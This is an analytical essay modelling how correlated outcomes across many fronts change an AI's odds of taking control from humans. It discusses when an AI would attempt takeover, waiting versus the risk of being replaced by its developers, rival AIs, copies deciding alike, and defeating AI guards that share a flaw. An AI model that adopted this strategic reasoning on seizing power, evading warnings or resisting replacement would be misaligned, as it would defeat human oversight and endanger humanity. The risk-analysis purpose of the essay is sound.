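In the attacker's example, the flaw is a fixed fact that the attacker doesn't know. Suppose the shared factor were instead the weather on the day of the attack, which has a 1/2 chance of being good. The attacker wins each front with probability 0.9 in good weather and 0.1 in bad. A blind attacker's overall chance of winning would still be 0.5, and the outcome correlation would still be 0.64. But a trial a month earlier would reveal nothing about that day's weather. An attacker defeated by bad weather could try again later with the same chance of winning, while one defeated because there was no flaw would almost certainly lose again.

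Engineers would call the uncertainty about the weather *aleatory* and the uncertainty about the flaw *epistemic*. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) define uncertainty as epistemic if the analyst sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise. They warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent. Pilch (2014), in *When the Safety and Security of the Free World are at Stake*, illustrates the difference with a 2% risk to an audience on its way home. If the risk is aleatory, 2% of the people will not get home safely, but if it is epistemic, there is a 2% chance that nobody will get home safely.

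Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, find that engineers still often mix the two kinds of uncertainty in their calculations, even though the theory is well understood. But a report from PNNL, an American national laboratory, mentions the view that the classification is unimportant if it wouldn't affect anyone's decision.

Pilch similarly advises spending money on reducing uncertainty only if the answer could change a decision. One free, unnoticed trial can change an attacker's decision only if the loss from defeat is between a ninth and nine times the gain from victory. In that range, the attacker should attack after a success and stay out after a failure. If the loss is smaller, the attacker should attack even after a failed trial. If it is larger, one success isn't enough to justify an attack, though two or three might be.

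Planners can treat a fixed fact as chance for a single attack if nobody can investigate it before the decision. The fact still matters when they plan a second attack, because the first provides evidence about it.

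## What correlation does to the argument that AI takeover odds would jump

Some writers on AI risk expect AI systems to go from almost no chance of taking control from humans to near certainty, with little in between. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a gap between the time when an AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone and the time when it must never try, because it would succeed. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a reader with a background in social science and national security, objects that even vastly superior forces sometimes lose, so there should be a wide range of capability in which an AI might or might not win.

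Steepening could explain why that range would be narrow:

1. To take control, an AI would have to win on many fronts, such as escaping its developer's servers, acquiring computers and money, and defeating armed forces.
2. Given the two sides' strengths, the results on different fronts are largely independent.
3. The AI's overall odds therefore jump from near zero to near one within a narrow band of relative power.
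4. AI systems improve quickly and in steps, so few of them would ever face middling odds.
5. A system below the band would not try and one above it would succeed, so humans would see few failed attempts and get little warning.

This argument is a reconstruction, since neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor Kokotajlo derive the gap from independent fronts. Kokotajlo expected in a 2020 post that the dangerous range of ability would be very narrow. The semi-outsider reviewer found no stated reason in the book for the gap and suggested two. An AI might improve itself so fast that the uncertain period hardly matters, or it might wait until success is assured. Several people who replied to the review defended the idea that it would wait.

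Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, partly supports the premise that takeover involves many fronts. In the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Barak objects to treating takeover as a single event, because it draws on several abilities, such as hacking and making biological weapons, that AI will probably develop at different times. But Barak expects this to make the danger increase more gradually. Another participant in the discussion expects the band of uncertain odds "to be pretty narrow" and thinks a new model might skip it altogether.

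An AI also may not need to win on most fronts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic case for AI risk assumes a system that could easily take over by many methods. If one method is enough, correlation between their outcomes would help the defenders, because the AI would have fewer separate chances to succeed.

### The odds at half and at double strength

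Suppose an AI needs to win a majority of fronts, and Tullock's formula with r = 1 gives its odds on each. The last column uses the one-factor normal model with a latent correlation of 0.25.

| AI's strength relative to the defence | One front | 101 independent fronts | Very many correlated fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.20 | below 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| One half | 0.33 | 0.0003 | 0.19 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
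| Double | 0.67 | 0.9997 | 0.81 |
| Four times | 0.80 | above 0.9999 | 0.95 |

An AI half as strong as the defence would take control about 3 times in 10,000 if the fronts were independent, but about 1 time in 5 if they were correlated. When the AI is twice as strong as the defence, correlation helps the humans, raising their chance of surviving an attack from almost zero to about 1 in 5.

With 101 independent fronts, the AI's odds rise from 10% to 90% as its relative strength grows from 0.77 to 1.29. With the correlated fronts, its relative strength has to grow from 0.35 to 2.8 for the same rise. If its relative strength doubled every year, the uncertain period would last about nine months with independent fronts and three years with correlated ones. If it doubled every month, the two periods would be three weeks and three months, so fast progress could make the uncertain period short even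 when the fronts are correlated.

The value of 0.25 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how closely the fronts of a takeover attempt would depend on one another, and the known correlations between AI models' errors were mostly measured on test questions. But even a latent correlation of 0.05 would matter, because the uncertain period would last about 16 months if relative strength doubled every year.

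A stricter winning rule would shift the range of relative strength over which the AI's odds climb, but correlation would still widen that range. If the AI needed to win four fifths of 101 independent fronts, its chance of winning would rise from 10% to 90% as its strength grew from 2.9 to 5.4 times the defence's. With a latent correlation of 0.25 and very many fronts, the same rise would take an increase from 1.2 to 11 times. An AI exactly as strong as the defence would then have a 7% chance, compared with practically none if the fronts were independent.

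Only some kinds of correlation would smooth the jump. Rare shocks that decide every front together leave most of it in place, and uncertainty about which side is stronger smooths only an outsider's forecast. The objection to the jump therefore holds only if a shared factor, such as a flaw that may or may not exist in every defence, varies even when the two sides' strengths are known.

### Which odds an AI would accept

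An AI with middling odds of success would attempt a takeover early only if it were willing to risk failure. In a later essay, Carlsmith compares this choice to that of an employee who has a 50% chance of stealing $10 million from her company and getting away with it. She would consider how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money for a life in hiding, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. An AI deciding whether to seize power would weigh similar things, along with its chance of success.

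Carlsmith assumes that the AI roughly maximises expected value, which makes it possible to write the choice as a formula. Let S be the value of success to the AI, after subtracting whatever it dislikes doing along the way. Let F be the value of a failed attempt and B the value of its best alternative to a takeover. If success is better than failure, an attempt is worthwhile when

chance of success > (B − F) / (S − F)

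If the AI values success at 100 (S), failure at 0 (F) and peaceful work at 50 (B), it needs a chance of success above 50% to prefer attempting a takeover. Developers could raise that threshold to 80% by making peaceful work more rewarding to the AI (B = 80), making failure worse for it (F = −150), or training it to dislike lying and harming people so much that success is worth less to it (S = 62.5). In the classic argument, the AI is so powerful that failure hardly matters and it can find a route that avoids anything it dislikes, so even a slight preference for ruling the world is enough.

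The next table shows how strong the AI must be, relative to the defence, before it attacks.

| Lowest odds the AI accepts | 101 independent fronts | Very many correlated fronts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1.4 | 3.9 |

Suppose a reckless AI would attack at 5% odds of success, while a cautious one would wait for 95%. If each AI's relative strength doubled every year, the reckless one would attack about one year earlier than the cautious one if the fronts were independent, and about four years earlier if they were correlated. An AI's motives are therefore nearly irrelevant to the timing when the fronts are independent, but correlation makes reckless AIs attack sooner and cautious ones later, so the amount of warning depends heavily on what the AI wants.

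Nobody knows what thresholds real systems would have. *AI can win a conflict against us*, on the educational website AISafety.info, suggests that an AI roughly as powerful as humans might make deals with them rather than fight. But a commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guesses that such systems would place almost no value on the best peaceful alternative, because their goals would hardly overlap with ours. If failure is no worse for them than being left in place, they would accept very poor odds. Humans would then probably see failed attempts before a successful one, though any attempt might succeed.

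An AI can also attack too early by mistake. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video-game character known for charging in before the plan was ready, argues that faulty systems could guarantee early warnings. It says that at least some AI models will probably keep making foolish errors, and that very intelligent people make them too.

Independent fronts would make such misjudgements more likely to end in failure. Suppose an AI attacks when it believes its odds have reached 90%, but it has overestimated its relative strength by half. Its true odds are only 22% on 101 independent fronts, but 79% on the correlated fronts, because the odds there change less for the same error. So independent fronts would make failed attempts rare only if AI systems also knew their own strength accurately.

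### Why an AI might not wait

If an AI's odds of a successful takeover are rising, it may gain by waiting even when it would accept its current odds. *Can the AI afford to wait* argues that waiting is risky too, because developers frequently retrain and replace their models, and a new version may not share the old one's goals. Systems may therefore attempt takeover earlier than the usual story suggests.

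Suppose an AI starts at half the defence's strength, doubles its relative strength every year, and decides once a year whether to attack. Each year, its developers have a 70% chance of replacing it first. It cares only about taking over, so it values peaceful work no more than a failed attack.

| Years it plans to wait | Chance of surviving and winning, 101 independent fronts | Same, very many correlated fronts |
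|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 19% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 9% | 7% |

The AI does best to wait until it has caught up with the defence if the fronts are independent, but to attack immediately if they are correlated, even though it will fail four times out of five. If the yearly risk of replacement is only 30%, however, it should wait two years in either case. Correlation therefore leads to early attempts only when the AI also has little to lose or good reason to hurry.

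Rival AIs can provide that reason. Suppose an AI must beat humanity and then every other AI with ambitions of its own, and that each contender is equally likely to win the final struggle. If its chance of beating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of contenders starts at one and grows by 50% a year, it should wait until it is certain to beat humanity. By then there are about 15 contenders, including itself, so its chance of winning everything is 7%. If the growth rates are swapped, its chance of winning everything falls every year from the initial 1%, so it should attack at once.

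A slowly improving AI may therefore be more dangerous in the short run than a faster one. Its rivals would also have reasons to report it to humans or help to stop it. They might instead form an alliance, though its members would know they might have to fight each other afterwards.

### Correlated choices and correlated results

An AI has a *decisive strategic advantage* if it is powerful enough to achieve complete control of the world. Carlsmith treats this as one extreme of a broader danger, in which several systems could disempower humanity together. They might coordinate, or they might each seek power separately. Separate attempts can also happen close together or over a long period, which gives four kinds of advantage:

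| Kind | What would defeat humanity |
|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over |
| Coordination | Several AIs work together |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power separately at about the same time |
| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power separately over a long period |

If humans keep power widely distributed, they may be able to avoid a unilateral takeover, but that could mean relying on some AI systems to restrain others. Preventing those systems from communicating secretly would make coordination harder, but they could still seek power separately at the same time. A war might give them all an opportunity, or one system's open rebellion might encourage the rest. Humans can deal more easily with long-term correlation, where the systems seek power at different times, because they have time to contain one system before the next one acts.

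In the last two kinds, the AIs' choices are correlated, whereas correlation between fronts is between results. Suppose that 11 AI systems each have a 10% chance of seeking power and a 40% chance of succeeding if they do, and that humanity loses control if at least six succeed.

| | Results independent | Results always the same |
|---|---|---|
| Choices independent | 2 in a million | 1 in 8,000 |
| Choices always the same | 2.5% | 4% |

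A shared motive is far more dangerous here than shared luck, because six systems cannot succeed unless at least six try. Carlsmith expects copies of one model to be highly correlated in whether they are aligned, that is, have the motives their developers intended. Models from different companies would also be somewhat correlated if the companies train them in similar ways. The measured correlations between models' errors are weak evidence of correlated motives, since two systems can fail the same test questions and still have different motives.

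Correlated choices also affect how much warning humans get. In the discussion of the post, Barak observes that many copies of a system may be running at once, so developers might catch some of them even if escaping was a sensible choice for each. If 100 copies each have a 2% chance of acting too early, and they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. If they all decide alike, the chance that any copy acts too early is 2%, but in that case they all do.

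### What a wider band would not solve

Correlation would give humans little warning if an AI could privately learn the state of the shared factor before attacking. At half the defence's strength, the AI would win about one time in five on the correlated fronts. If it knew when those times were, it would attack only then and almost always succeed. Humans would face the same risk of takeover but see almost no failed attempts, which is worse for them than the narrow band that comes with independent fronts. An AI that had to learn by trial would give defenders some chance to notice its attempts.

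The defence may depend on AI systems with a common flaw. Carlsmith thinks restricting a superintelligent AI would probably take a lot of work by other very capable AIs. Suppose ten AI guards each have a 10% chance of failing, and an attacker must get past all of them. If their failures are independent, the attacker succeeds once in 10 billion attempts. If a shared shock makes all ten hold or fail together a quarter of the time, the attacker succeeds about once in 40. Companies could easily overlook this danger, because each guard would still stop nine attacks out of ten when tested alone.

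A one-in-five chance of losing control is also a terrible risk to take for a warning. If five systems each attempted a takeover in turn with that chance of success, and the outcomes were independent, at least one would succeed about two thirds of the time. The total risk would be lower if all five attempts depended on the same flaw, because the first failure would be evidence that the flaw did not exist. It would also be lower if the first failure led humans to stop or to repair their defences.

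Even then, surviving a weak AI's attack would not show that humans could control a stronger one. A commenter on Barak's post quotes the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which compare this to testing a colleague, Bob, as pretend dictator of a town before putting him in charge of the country. Bob may behave well only because the townspeople can still stop him. Another comment argues that even if progress is gradual, humans still have to apply lessons from failures they survive to conditions in which a failure would kill them. This version of the argument doesn't depend on a narrow band, so correlation between fronts doesn't answer it.

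Barak replies that AI systems will gradually take on more responsibility, and that humans will see increasingly large failures along the way. If catastrophe still follows, Barak expects that humans will have "had many shots and missed them all". Correlation between fronts partly supports this view, because it gives systems with intermediate power a real chance of taking over, and so a reason to try.

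But the systems that give in to the temptation to attempt a takeover will tend to be the reckless ones. An AI that waits for 95% odds of success would behave well until it was nearly four times as strong as the defence. Developers who removed the motives behind each failed attempt might be left with systems that were merely more patient. A participant in the discussion has a related worry that training against visible misbehaviour could eliminate it without fixing the underlying problem.

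### A gradual shift in plain sight

Gradualists think power will pass to AI systems slowly enough for humans to watch and respond. Some people think the AI work of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu will destroy the world. In a reply, Barnett et al. (2025) complain that these critics have no standard argument to answer, and treat Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one.

Gradualists point out that a few countries or companies usually hold far more power than the rest, but a single one rarely holds over 80% of it. AI systems come from competing developers and differ in their training, so even a large number of them would not automatically act as one. Their ability to coordinate would probably grow in small steps, and people could see influence becoming more concentrated before it was too late.

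An AI that could win a war might prefer not to fight one. It could grow rich by trading within the law, while fighting would destroy resources and risk defeat. Correlation between fronts strengthens this argument because it makes the stronger side less certain to win. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one is worth nothing. If the fronts were correlated, an AI twice as strong as the defence would choose peace if peace was worth at least 81. With 101 independent fronts, peace would have to be worth at least 99.97.

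There are good replies to this. Humans have often seen a danger coming and still done little, as with climate change. An AI that expects to lose its advantage, for instance because humans are about to build a better system, has a reason to act soon. It may also think a war is worth heavy losses if winning would give it control of everything afterwards.

A gradual change in power need not produce a gradual change in odds. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a critic who thinks that if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fast, humans will get more than one chance to make AI safe. This does not follow if the fronts are independent, because an AI whose relative strength doubles smoothly every year could go from a 10% to a 90% chance of takeover in nine months. With a latent correlation of 0.25 between fronts, the critic's inference is more reasonable, since the same rise in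 odds takes three years.

EleutherAI, an AI research group, reached a similar picture of gradual change with a model that doesn't include a fight. The model tracks the AI labour that builds new AI and divides it into work that supports human oversight and work that undermines it. In the central estimate, the share that undermines oversight settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that the researchers treat as high risk. Humans usually lose control smoothly in the model, without a single moment of handover, but this can happen fast. In the median failing case, the share passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI labour has caught up with human labour, and in the fastest cases it takes about five months.

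The model is exploratory, and many of its inputs are uncertain. In the model, observed misbehaviour usually rises along with the real amount, so humans would often get some warning. But uncooperative systems also weaken the monitoring, and every safe path has an unsafe one that looks almost the same.
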